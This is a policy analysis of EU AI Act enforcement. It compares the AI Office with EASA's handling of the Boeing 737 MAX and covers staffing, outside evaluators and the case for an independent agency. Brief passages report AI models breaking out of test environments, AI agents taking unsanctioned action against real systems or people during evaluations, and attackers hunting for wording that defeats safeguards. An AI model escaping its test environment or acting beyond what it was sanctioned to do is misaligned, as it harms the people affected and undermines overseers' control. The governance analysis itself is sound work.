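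Parliament and the Council set the basic safety requirements in the annexes to EASA's founding regulation. The Commission adopts binding rules on how certification works. EASA writes the detailed specifications, after consulting the public and replying in writing to comments. It also drafts many of the Commission's technical rules, and the Commission may not change those drafts without first coordinating with EASA.

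A certificate covers one design, and EASA mostly has to decide whether that design meets requirements the agency has already announced. This fits the delegation case law fairly comfortably. Under the 2018 regulation, EASA must hear the company and give reasons for its decision. The company then has two months to appeal to a board of appeal, but this does not suspend the decision. If the board agrees with the company, it sends the case back to EASA for a new decision. The company can go to the EU courts only after the board's decision. In *Heli-Flight* (T-102/13), the General Court looked only for manifest errors in EASA's refusal to approve flights by a particular helicopter.

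The Commission also keeps some decisions for itself. EASA can exempt a company from a requirement, but if the exemption lasts more than eight months, the Commission checks whether it is justified and can end it. Only the Commission can impose fines, which it does at EASA's request and only if other measures would be inadequate or disproportionate. The fines can reach 4% of a company's turnover. EASA probably has little need for the power to fine, because suspending an airliner's certificate would cost its manufacturer far more than a fine.

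EASA also has discretion over some of the standards it applies. When it writes a special condition for a new kind of fuel tank, it makes a rule for a product it is already assessing. The one-in-a-billion figure is in EASA's guidance, while the lawmakers' annex requires only that worse failures be less likely. In practice, then, an agency has set a numerical limit on the risk passengers must accept. This causes little controversy because EASA inherited the figure from earlier regulators, manufacturers know how to work with it, and American rules are similar.

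### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, the FAA led the assessment and EASA validated the result for Europe. An EU–US agreement set out how closely EASA should examine an American design. EASA focused on the features it knew were new, including the engines, the cockpit displays and the electronic control of panels on the wings. Both regulators approved the aircraft in March 2017.

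Nobody had properly told EASA how important MCAS was. This flight control function could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and it depended on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. Under EASA's guidance, a major failure can acceptably happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

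A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with repeated nose-down movements, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed. According to the preliminary accident report, its crew had switched off the automatic trim, as the checklist required, but could not get the manual trim wheel to work. The two crashes killed 346 people.

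EASA grounded the 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did, so it had always had the legal power to disagree with the FAA. But in 2017 it lacked the information to do so and had grown used to relying on the FAA. Its director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that the agreement had progressively reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved (AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021)).

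EASA set four conditions for the aircraft's return, which AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* lists:

- Investigators had to understand the two accidents sufficiently.
- EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory.
- EASA had to complete its own, wider review of the design.
- Boeing 737 MAX crews had to receive adequate training.

About 20 EASA experts worked on the case for some 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They reviewed the whole flight control system as well as MCAS, flew the aircraft and tested failures in simulators. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes several problems missed in the original certification. For example, a fault in one bundle of wires could move the tailplane without a command from the pilots. Some failures also had different effects in the simulator from those Boeing had predicted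 in its documents, and EASA found that Boeing had given too little attention to how crews behave.

In January 2021 EASA let the aircraft fly again, with new software, rewiring, a working alert for when the two sensors disagreed, revised procedures and extra training. Airlines had to test the sensors and fly each aircraft once without passengers. EASA also banned a type of high-precision approach, because simulator tests had not shown that crews could fly it safely after certain sensor failures. Boeing agreed to develop a further improvement to the sensor system, first for a later version of the aircraft and then for those already in service.

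Ky said that EASA "did not rely on others" for its flight tests and simulator sessions, which is nearly true. For one failure case, EASA relied partly on tests by other authorities because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. This small exception shows that a regulator's independence can depend on access to the manufacturer's equipment.

Regulators had allowed Boeing to keep the 737's cockpit warning system, which met the standards of an earlier generation but not the latest ones. In its review, EASA found several weaknesses in the system but accepted it with new procedures, partly because thousands of older 737s had flown with it without revealing an unsafe condition. A stricter regulator might have demanded a modern system. A regulator evaluating a newly released frontier model would have no comparable service record to rely on.

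### Does the comparison with AI hold?

EASA certifies aircraft that no outsider could check completely, which is one encouraging precedent for AI regulation. Its method of choosing what to examine would suit an AI agency well. The agency could accept a provider's routine tests and spend its own time on capabilities that are new, could do serious harm or come from a company with a poor record. But the 737 MAX shows that this method can fail when the regulator depends on the company to say what is new. An AI agency should therefore run some broad tests of its own before deciding what to examine.

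Flying one aircraft for the billion hours needed to prove that a failure is rare enough would take more than 100,000 years, so engineers combine the known failure rates of parts instead. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both sensors, which is why EASA was so concerned about a bundle of wires.

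AI safeguards are much harder to combine in this way. Suppose a model's training stops 99% of harmful requests and a separate filter also stops 99%. If the two failed independently, only one harmful request in 10,000 would get through. But an attacker, unlike a storm hitting an aircraft, will keep looking for wording that defeats both.

Testing alone gives limited assurance. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. For a model that receives a million similar requests a day, that would allow up to about 3,000 failures daily. Whether this matters depends on the harm, and regulators have no agreed scale for how often a model may, for example, help someone write malicious software.

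AI also has far fewer well-documented accidents than aviation. EASA's founding regulation required it to update its specifications in light of "world wide aircraft experience in service". After a crash, independent investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what they find. With AI, much of the evidence stays on the provider's computers. Harm from a model can also be harder to notice than the loss of an airliner, because people may not trace it back to the model.

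Aviation regulators also began without this record, and AI regulators must start somewhere. That is a good reason to collect incident reports and require providers to preserve their logs, but it doesn't justify a certificate that implies the kind of assurance an airliner has.

EASA is still working out how to approve machine learning in aircraft. It says it published a second version of its guidance in March 2024 and that its scientific committee was still studying the more advanced uses in 2025. Machine learning systems in aircraft usually have a defined job, such as helping a pilot to land, so they should be easier to certify than a general-purpose model.

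The rules on minor changes might be useful sooner. An agency could examine large updates to a model and let a trusted provider approve small ones itself. But somebody would have to define "small". An update that takes an afternoon to write could remove a safeguard, and Boeing's treatment of MCAS shows how badly a company can misjudge the importance of its own change.

European regulators will also have to decide how far to trust American ones. Most frontier developers are American, and if a US body has already tested a model, repeating the work in Brussels will look wasteful. Sharing results makes sense, provided the EU's evaluators can see the underlying data and are skilled enough to disagree with the conclusions. EASA had been certifying aircraft for about 15 years when it grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and its engineers still needed 20 months to decide what had to change.

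## Technical capacity: staff, tools and outside experts at the AI Office

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand a frontier model's weights, but it also needs people who know what to do with them. The capacity to evaluate a model is separate from the legal power to do so, and it has several parts:

- staff who can design a test and work out what the results mean
- computing power to run the test, often thousands of times
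- secure facilities, so that nobody steals the weights and the model cannot reach outside systems
- access to the model in a form that suits the test
- independence from the company that made it

The AI Act mostly helps the AI Office get access to models. The Commission has to hire, buy or borrow the staff, tools and expertise needed to evaluate them, and borrowing can weaken its independence. For example, if the AI Office runs its tests on a provider's servers, it spends less on computing but has to check that the model it is testing is the one the provider sells.

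### How many people enforce the rules

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that number. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Those hires would have brought the total to about 160, but the European Commission's *European AI Office* page still listed more than 125 in May 2026. At the end of July a Commission official gave the total as 145, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

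Only about half of these people enforce the AI Act. The official counted 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit, while the other units deal with matters such as robotics, health and innovation policy. The safety unit is the one that deals with the risks of the most advanced models, and reports of its size differ:

- more than 40 in June 2026, according to commissioner Henna Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*
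- 36 on 28 July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*
- 38 two days later, according to the Commission official
- about 40 in late September, according to a New York Times article that Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarised

These figures are compatible. A unit that is hiring and losing people can grow or shrink by a few in three months, and some counts may include trainees or national experts on loan. The word "enforcement" causes more confusion, because it can mean the safety unit alone or both units, which together had 71 people according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The larger figure better measures enforcement staff as a whole, but many of the 71 are presumably lawyers. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity,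 so probably 20 to 40 of its staff could help test a model.

In November 2025 the Commission planned to hire another 53 people for the AI Office, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By July 2026 the number was 38, and the Commission had only proposed these posts, although an Associated Press story, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026), described them as a new team about to start monitoring companies.

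They are most likely the same posts as the "approximately 40" that the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists for 2027. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the EU budget. Some of the posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The AI Office also has to supervise the chatbots and other systems that the 2026 amendment brought under its control, so it will get far fewer than 40 new evaluators.

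### Pay and staff rules

In autumn 2025 the AI Office's safety unit had no head. The office also had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the job had closed in December 2024, Transformer reported. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had the job by the time enforcement began in August 2026, according to Politis. AI companies released several generations of models in the meantime.

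The AI Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the EU's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so it can do little to match an outside offer.

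Pay is not the only factor in recruitment. The AI Office's safety unit has hired people from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. But at least two of the Office's staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

The EU's staff rules narrow the choice further. The posts planned for 2027 are for contract agents, whom the Commission hires for limited periods when it has too few permanent officials in a specialised field. The conditions for a technical post, in the Commission's call and the European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), include the following:

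- The applicant must be a citizen of an EU member state.
- She must know one official EU language thoroughly and a second one satisfactorily.
- She must pass the EU's general selection test for contract agents.
- Her first contract lasts one year, and the first nine months are probation.
- The Commission can extend the contract, but only up to six years in total.

The citizenship rule probably does the most damage. The Commission cannot employ an American, British or Indian researcher in one of these posts, even if she lives in Brussels and is the best candidate. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that Europe has few such experts, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities like London and Paris. One argument for the rule is that evaluators may handle trade secrets and model weights that foreign governments would want. The language rule makes sense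 for an institution with 24 official languages, but it does not improve tests of a model's hacking ability.

Observers also blame political pressure to balance nationalities. The European Commission encourages applications from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, but it reserves no posts for them and recruits on merit, so any pressure is informal.

The six-year limit also means that an evaluator could spend nearly all her permitted time on one AI case if it took as long as the infringement case against Roche, which lasted five years. EU agencies can sometimes offer contract agents indefinite contracts, but the AI Office's posts come with the limit. The Commission could instead hire more evaluators as temporary agents, a separate category it uses for "highly specialised tasks", among other things.

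Hiring takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. The Commission could hire faster without changing any law.

### Expertise the AI Office can borrow

The Scientific Panel's 60 members outnumber the safety unit's staff. The European Commission appointed them for two years, and they serve in a personal capacity. Since October they have helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the case affected the EU, and what the companies changed as a result.

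Helping to choose questions is a good use of part-time experts, because a well-chosen question can save months of correspondence. Fewer of them will be able to run evaluations, which take weeks of full-time work. In late November the panel was still discussing the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

The AI Office can draw on the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. That centre opened in 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act by examining how large platforms' algorithms work. The AI Office can use these researchers without a tender, but the Commission has to recruit them under much the same rules as the Office's own staff. For cyber risks, the Commission can also turn to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

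Contractors do some of the most specialised work. The AI Office's tender for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission divided it into six lots, five for particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and one for software to run evaluations. The lots average about €1.5 million each, which would not pay for many researchers at the salaries AI companies offer.

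Under the tender notice reposted in AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors would hold workshops on how a model could cause harm, draw up scenarios and thresholds, and develop evaluation tools private to the Commission. The Commission should set the final thresholds itself, because they are partly a policy choice.

In February SecureBio (2026) announced that its consortium had won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium, which also includes SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights. The US government had already awarded SecureBio a contract for similar tests. FAR.AI and SecureBio are both American, so contracts let the AI Office use specialists it could not employ.

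### Conflicts of interest among outside experts

Few people can test a frontier model well. Lawfare described the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". Many of these evaluators have worked for an AI company, hope to work for one, or sell services to one.

Providers that follow the industry's code of practice may also hire external evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026, seven weeks before enforcement began, the AI Office was still asking experts how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. An organisation could therefore test a model for its provider and later apply to test that provider's next model for the Commission.

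The Commission's check on experts' past contracts does little to address future conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes to work for a provider next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. GovAI reported that alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind in 2025, as well as to the US Senate and the UK institute. These moves are not improper, and those alumni may have had no part in the work for the Commission.

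Evaluators that raise money by warning about dangerous AI, on the other hand, have some reason to conclude that a model is dangerous.

The Commission can't exclude everyone with such ties, but it could publish the experts' interests and have two unconnected teams run the most important tests. The AI Office's own staff could rerun a sample of the tests, which is another reason to employ good evaluators even if contractors do most of the work.

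### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government opened the AI Security Institute in 2023, under another name, but unlike the EU's AI Office, the institute had no law to enforce. Transformer reported that by August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, while the whole AI Office had about half the institute's total. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

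The UK's AI Security Institute can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles and pay more than the usual civil service rates. The *Expression of Interest* for its red team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, gives a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000, still far below what AI companies pay. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, credits its freedom from much of the government's bureaucracy for its success, and the early money surely helped.

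The institute advertises "pre-release access to multiple frontier models and ample compute" in another *Expression of Interest*, for its cyber and autonomous systems team. Companies give this access voluntarily. They may be more open with a skilled tester that cannot fine them, and they also learn about flaws before release. But a company can withdraw its cooperation, and the institute cannot force the company to fix anything.

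*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study had the power to act on their findings, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

More staff and money don't make testing safe. In July 2026 the UK institute disclosed 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. The AI Office would face the same danger if it tested such agents itself. Causing such an incident would be embarrassing for the Office, which is now asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain incidents of this kind.

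### Access to Mythos

Until August 2026 the EU also depended on companies' goodwill. Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm that spring, and campaigners later called it the leading example of a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU could enforce its rules on such models.

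In an answer in June, Virkkunen listed the AI Office's staff and pointed to help from ENISA. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had by then offered ENISA access to Mythos.

Offering ENISA access was useful because the main worry about Mythos was cyberattacks, and ENISA has specialists in defending against them. But ENISA does not enforce the AI Act. A company that grants access voluntarily can choose who gets it, how long it lasts and which safeguards stay on during the tests. The UK institute had been negotiating such terms for years and had more evaluators to use the access.

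The Commission can now set the terms for evaluating a model on the EU market. But if a provider keeps a model off that market and shows it only to selected partners, it can argue that the AI Act's rules on models do not apply. The Commission would then again need the provider's voluntary cooperation, and its chances of getting it would depend largely on whether the provider thought the Commission's evaluators had something to offer.

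### How many people would be enough?

The think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported that eight think tanks have asked for the same number in an open letter. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

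Supervising models takes lawyers as well as evaluators, so the 71 people in both units are a fairer starting point for comparison with the 160, though some of them work on other parts of the Act. AI Founders compared the 160 with only the safety unit's 36 staff, which makes the gap look more than fourfold. If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, it will have about 111 people. Keeping them would then become the harder task. If 120 of the 160 were contract agents who each stayed the full six years, the Commission would have to replace 20 of them every year to keep the total at 160.

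Any estimate of how many staff the AI Office needs depends on how thorough its evaluations are. Suppose ten providers each release two frontier models a year and the office tests every model for five kinds of risk, which makes 100 evaluations a year. If each evaluation takes two people one month, the office needs 17 full-time evaluators. If each takes four people three months, it needs 100, and adding lawyers and managers would soon bring the total to 160.

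One reply to Pour Demain is that a regulator doesn't have to match the companies' laboratories. EASA certifies airliners with far fewer engineers than manufacturers employ, because it mostly checks the manufacturers' evidence. The AI Office started similarly, with the information requests that Mätzler describes. An expert named Touzet told Tech Policy Press that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models.

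Pour Demain might accept much of this. In November it joined other groups in an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That is a request for better auditors, and a few auditors can achieve a lot. If a provider has misreported one in 20 of its test results, an evaluator who reruns 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one misreported result.

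Rerunning a provider's tests cannot reveal a danger that the provider never tested for. Checking more of Boeing's calculations, for example, would not necessarily have exposed the importance of MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The AI Office needs some people who can identify missing tests and run them. It may need fewer than 160 of them, but AI companies pay the most to keep people with these skills.

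## Independence: moving enforcement out of the Commission, and how long it would take

A regulator is independent when neither politicians nor the companies it supervises can decide how it handles an individual case. Without that independence, a commissioner could shelve a case to protect a trade deal, even if the Commission had more evaluators. Lawmakers would still write the rules for an independent regulator, and courts would still review its decisions.

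A regulator can have independence, expertise or legal power without having all three. The UK's AI Security Institute has expertise but no power over companies. EASA had the power to certify aircraft in 2003 but hardly any engineers. The AI Office has legal power and some expertise but little independence, because it works inside a department that answers to a commissioner and its decisions are legally the Commission's.

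A law that declares a regulator independent doesn't necessarily make it so. Bruegel cites Koop and Hanretty's study of competition authorities in 30 countries, which found that those with more formal independence had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Bruegel also cites two other studies that found this benefit disappears if governments keep some control in practice.

### The case for moving enforcement

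The Commission proposes laws, enforces some of them, reviews how well they work and negotiates with foreign governments. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (de Streel and Meyers, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, argues that these jobs conflict. A Commission that needs a government's vote for a new law may hesitate to take that government to court. It may also go easy on its own laws when reviewing them, as de Streel and Meyers think it did in its 2020 and 2024 reviews of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If it seems willing to mix regulation with geopolitics, foreign governments will try to bargain over enforcement.

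EU law protects national telecoms regulators from political influence but gives no such protection to the Commission's regulatory work. The Treaties make the Commission independent of national governments, but not of the European Parliament. In 2022 Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner, said that the Commission could not enforce data protection rules because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to do it. The Charter has no similar requirement for AI, but his remark is an awkward admission because the Commission now enforces so much digital law.

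Most frontier developers are American, so a case against one can easily become a trade dispute. Bruegel argues that the Commission has a history of yielding to trade threats. In July 2021 it suspended work on an EU digital levy under American pressure. In 2024 it removed sovereignty requirements from a planned security certificate for cloud services after the US threatened to shut European companies out of government contracts. But both concessions were about proposed rules rather than enforcement, so an independent enforcer would not have prevented them.

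Most of the evidence on enforcement concerns delay. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, recalls reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, lobbied in 2025 to postpone a penalty against Google because he feared it would endanger a trade truce with the US. Zenner and Koomen say that the Commission also delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally directed the delay of a fine over Google Search in early 2026.

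In July 2026, however, the Commission fined Google €890 million with new US tariffs looming (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). President Trump responded by threatening the EU with tariffs and a trade investigation (Digital Journal, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026), and the US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The Commission therefore does not always give in to US pressure. Delay alone could still do a lot of damage in AI, because a provider may have replaced the model by the time the Commission acts.

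Bruegel also worries that the Commission could make the opposite error and punish foreign companies to help European ones. It counted the phrase "protect European" in the Commission's digital policy documents and found that it rose from about four uses a year in 2000–2019 to 48 a year in 2020–2025. This is weak evidence, because the phrase may well have referred to protecting consumers rather than companies, and the Commission now publishes far more about digital policy.

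### The enforcement game

Bruegel uses a simple game to show how an independent agency could help. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the US chooses whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement gives the EU a benefit, B, and the US a smaller loss, L. A tariff starts a trade war in which the EU loses D_EU, which is larger than B, and the US loses D_US. The table uses invented numbers, with B = 3, L = 2, D_EU = 5 and D_US = 4.

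| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU: B − D_EU = −2; US: −L − D_US = −6 | EU: B = 3; US: −L = −2 |
| EU does not enforce | EU: −D_EU = −5; US: −D_US = −4 | EU: 0; US: 0 |

If neither side can commit in advance, the EU enforces and the US accepts it. Whatever the other side does, enforcing leaves the EU 3 points better off and imposing a tariff leaves the US 4 points worse off.

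If the US convincingly threatens to impose a tariff whenever the EU enforces, the EU's payoff is −2 from enforcing and 0 from not enforcing, so it gives in.

An independent agency would remove the bottom row, because the Commission could no longer call off enforcement. The US would get −6 with a tariff and −2 without one. Carrying out the threat would leave it 4 points worse off and would not stop enforcement, so Bruegel expects it to back down in the long run. Bruegel's example is Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026. The US State Department threatened retaliation, but the British government had no power to stop the investigation.

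The first weakness of this argument is that the US may retaliate anyway. Bruegel itself mentions the American tariffs of 2025 on vehicles from Canada and Mexico, which hurt American manufacturers. If an agency always enforces and the US retaliates with probability *p*, the EU's expected payoff is 3 − 5*p*. That is better than giving in only if *p* is below 60%, or B/D_EU in general. An independent agency is therefore a bet that the US will usually back down, and it commits the EU to a trade war if the US doesn't.

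### Can an agency yield?

The game also assumes that an agency cannot give in, which is too optimistic. Governments can appoint a cautious chair. Zenner and Koomen list several disputed appointments to European regulators, including Ireland's choice of a former Meta lobbyist as data protection commissioner. If the heads of national regulators vote on the agency's decisions, as they do at ESMA, some will come from countries with a lot of exports to lose.

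Agencies can respond to companies' pressure too. Bruegel cites a study that found American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Several of those regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are formally independent. The study shows a correlation, and banks that lobby may differ in other ways, but it hardly suggests that independence protects a regulator from such pressure.

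The *Meroni* doctrine limits how much discretion an EU agency can be given. If an agency needs the Commission's endorsement for its most sensitive decisions, as in bank resolution, the US can still press the Commission to refuse. An agency that can act alone avoids this problem, but lawmakers would have to limit its discretion much more tightly.

Finally, the US can press for a change in the law, as it did over the digital levy. This is slower and more public than delaying a case. Even the quick 2026 amendment to the AI Act took about eight months, whereas a commissioner can hold up a decision with a phone call. The EU could still yield to US pressure if an agency enforced the Act, but yielding would be harder and easier to notice, which is a decent reason to want an agency.

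Lawmakers can help an agency resist pressure. ESMA's chair and executive director serve five-year terms, renewable once, and can lose their jobs early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the post. Fees from supervised companies also reduce the threat of budget cuts.

The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), the EU's newest agency with power to fine companies, combines these protections. Its executive board, made up of a chair and five other independent full-time members, decides on breaches and fines without the Commission's endorsement. The Commission draws up a shortlist for the chair, Parliament examines it, and the Council appoints the chair. The financial groups AMLA supervises pay fees based on their size and risk.

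### What the EU could lose

The people who enforce a law learn where it fails, and at present they work in the same institution as the officials who draft the next version, so they can easily tell them. Bruegel warns that a separate agency might lose this influence, which could matter more than any single case. An agency could keep some influence by drafting rules itself, as EASA does with many of the Commission's technical rules, but aviation rules change more slowly than the AI Act.

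Commission officials also often stress the benefits of having related teams in the same organisation. Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI Office and the teams for online platforms have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that teams in separate organisations would coordinate better.

Accountability is the harder problem, because Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign through a vote of censure but could not remove an agency's chair for making an unpopular decision. Independence is meant to provide that protection, which works well when the agency's job is to establish facts. It is less attractive when the agency decides how much danger the public should accept from a model, since courts can check that the decision is lawful but voters have no say in its merits. Zenner and Koomen propose parliamentary hearings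 and an independent oversight board, which would at least make the agency explain its decisions.

### The forms an enforcer could take

Proposals for an AI agency are older than the AI Act. In *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) designed one to protect human rights and ethical values. While Parliament was negotiating the Act, its two lead negotiators proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to *The case for an EU AI Agency* by DIGITAL SME, a business association. The association supported the idea partly because it thought an agency could help small companies. Lawmakers kept the name "AI Office" but put the office inside the Commission.

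The table compares the main options now.

| Form | Legal basis | Powers over model providers | Staff | Funding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI Office | AI Act and a Commission decision | All the current ones | About 145, with 71 in the two enforcement units | EU budget | Commissioners can still intervene in cases |
| Executive agency | Commission decision under Regulation 58/2003 | None | Seconded officials and contract staff | EU budget | It cannot enforce rules against companies |
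| AI agency (Pavlidis) | New EU law | Direct supervision of high-risk entities | Not specified | Not specified | Governments fear losing sovereignty |
| European Digital Agency (de Streel and Meyers) | New EU law and changes to existing digital laws | Could take over all the Commission's enforcement powers | Not specified | Not specified | The Commission and national regulators would all lose powers |
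| Digital Enforcement Agency (Zenner and Koomen) | New law under Article 114 and changes to existing digital laws | Investigations, inspections, fines and remedies | 450–500 | EU budget and company fees | The Commission would lose powers and money |

Keeping the AI Office requires no new law, and the Commission could itself make the office somewhat more independent. De Streel and Meyers suggest separate teams for law-making, enforcement and evaluation. The Commission could also publish its reasons whenever it drops or postpones a case against the AI Office's advice. Commissioners would still make the final decision, but they would find it harder to drop or postpone a case unnoticed. De Streel and Meyers also raise the more radical idea of splitting the Commission into a political executive, a regulator and an agency for the internal market, which they admit could take a long time and make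 EU policy less coherent.

An executive agency could help with testing without enforcing anything, for example by managing contracts with outside evaluators or running a programme that pays for computing power. In 2019 a German government commission on competition law proposed a digital agency that would only gather information, and Zenner and Koomen note that the Commission could create such a body itself. They dismiss the idea because they think Europe's problem is an inability to act, not a lack of information. The EU has both problems with frontier models, so an executive agency might be more useful than they suggest. It would not be independent, however, because the Commission supervises its executive agencies and can close them.

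In the working paper *Guardians of the Digital Frontier*, Pavlidis (2024) proposed an agency that would supervise high-risk entities directly, while national authorities supervised the rest. He argued that differences between national supervisors would let companies choose the most lenient one. That was a good argument when he presented the paper in November 2023, but under the final AI Act the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. His argument now applies better to AI products that national authorities still oversee, such as recruitment tools.

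The European Digital Agency that de Streel and Meyers describe would be much broader. It could take over the Commission's enforcement of every digital law, while national regulators would handle complaints, check that companies obey its decisions and supervise smaller firms. An expert group recommended an EU-level digital regulator in 1994, and a report by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, proposed one again in 2024. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, all likely targets of such an agency, were among the organisations that helped to fund or inform the CERRE project. According to the paper, they bear no responsibility for its contents.

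Both Pavlidis and CERRE's paper use banking supervision as a model. In the eurozone, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the most important banks through joint teams with national authorities. A digital agency could easily copy the joint teams but not their legal basis, because the Treaties name the ECB and expressly allow the Council to give it supervisory tasks. They don't mention a digital agency, so its powers would have to satisfy *Meroni*.

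### Converting HaDEA

Zenner and Koomen have the most detailed plan. They would convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which has managed EU spending on health, digital technology, industry and space since 2021. Its programmes would move to other executive agencies, and it would instead enforce the AI Act and the laws on digital markets and online platforms. It would also handle some cross-border data cases where national authorities had failed to act.

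They estimate its staff by copying AMLA's ratio of about ten employees for each supervised company:

- 70 people for seven very large "gatekeeper" companies under the Digital Markets Act
- 180 for 17 or 18 companies under the Digital Services Act
- 140 for 10 to 14 companies in general-purpose AI and data processing
- 80 for seven or eight companies whose services affect elections and public debate

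This makes 470 people, but many companies appear on several lists. Zenner and Koomen count 20 to 24 different companies, so the agency would have about 20 employees per company, twice AMLA's ratio. The overlap may justify the larger staff, because checking a chatbot's safeguards is a different job from checking an app store's prices. The ratio is a guess, since nobody knows whether supervising a frontier developer takes as much work as supervising a bank.

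About 350 of the agency's staff would come from the Commission's enforcement teams. Zenner and Koomen acknowledge that this number relies on planned posts, not current employees. The agency would recruit only 100 to 150 new people, but it would inherit the transferred teams' shortage of evaluators.

The agency would get its own lines in the EU budget and fees from the companies. The Commission already charges the largest online platforms a fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income, but it has no equivalent fee for model providers. Under the same formula, a frontier developer with high revenue and no profit would pay nothing, so a fee based on turnover or computing power would be better.

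Zenner and Koomen present converting HaDEA as faster and less controversial than founding a new agency. HaDEA has offices in Brussels, personnel and accounting systems, and few defenders of its present mandate. But an executive agency cannot enforce rules against companies, so Parliament and the Council would have to adopt a founding law and amend the various digital laws. In substance, they would be creating a new agency in HaDEA's existing offices. It might not stay in Brussels either, because governments compete to host EU agencies and some would surely ask why this one had to be there.

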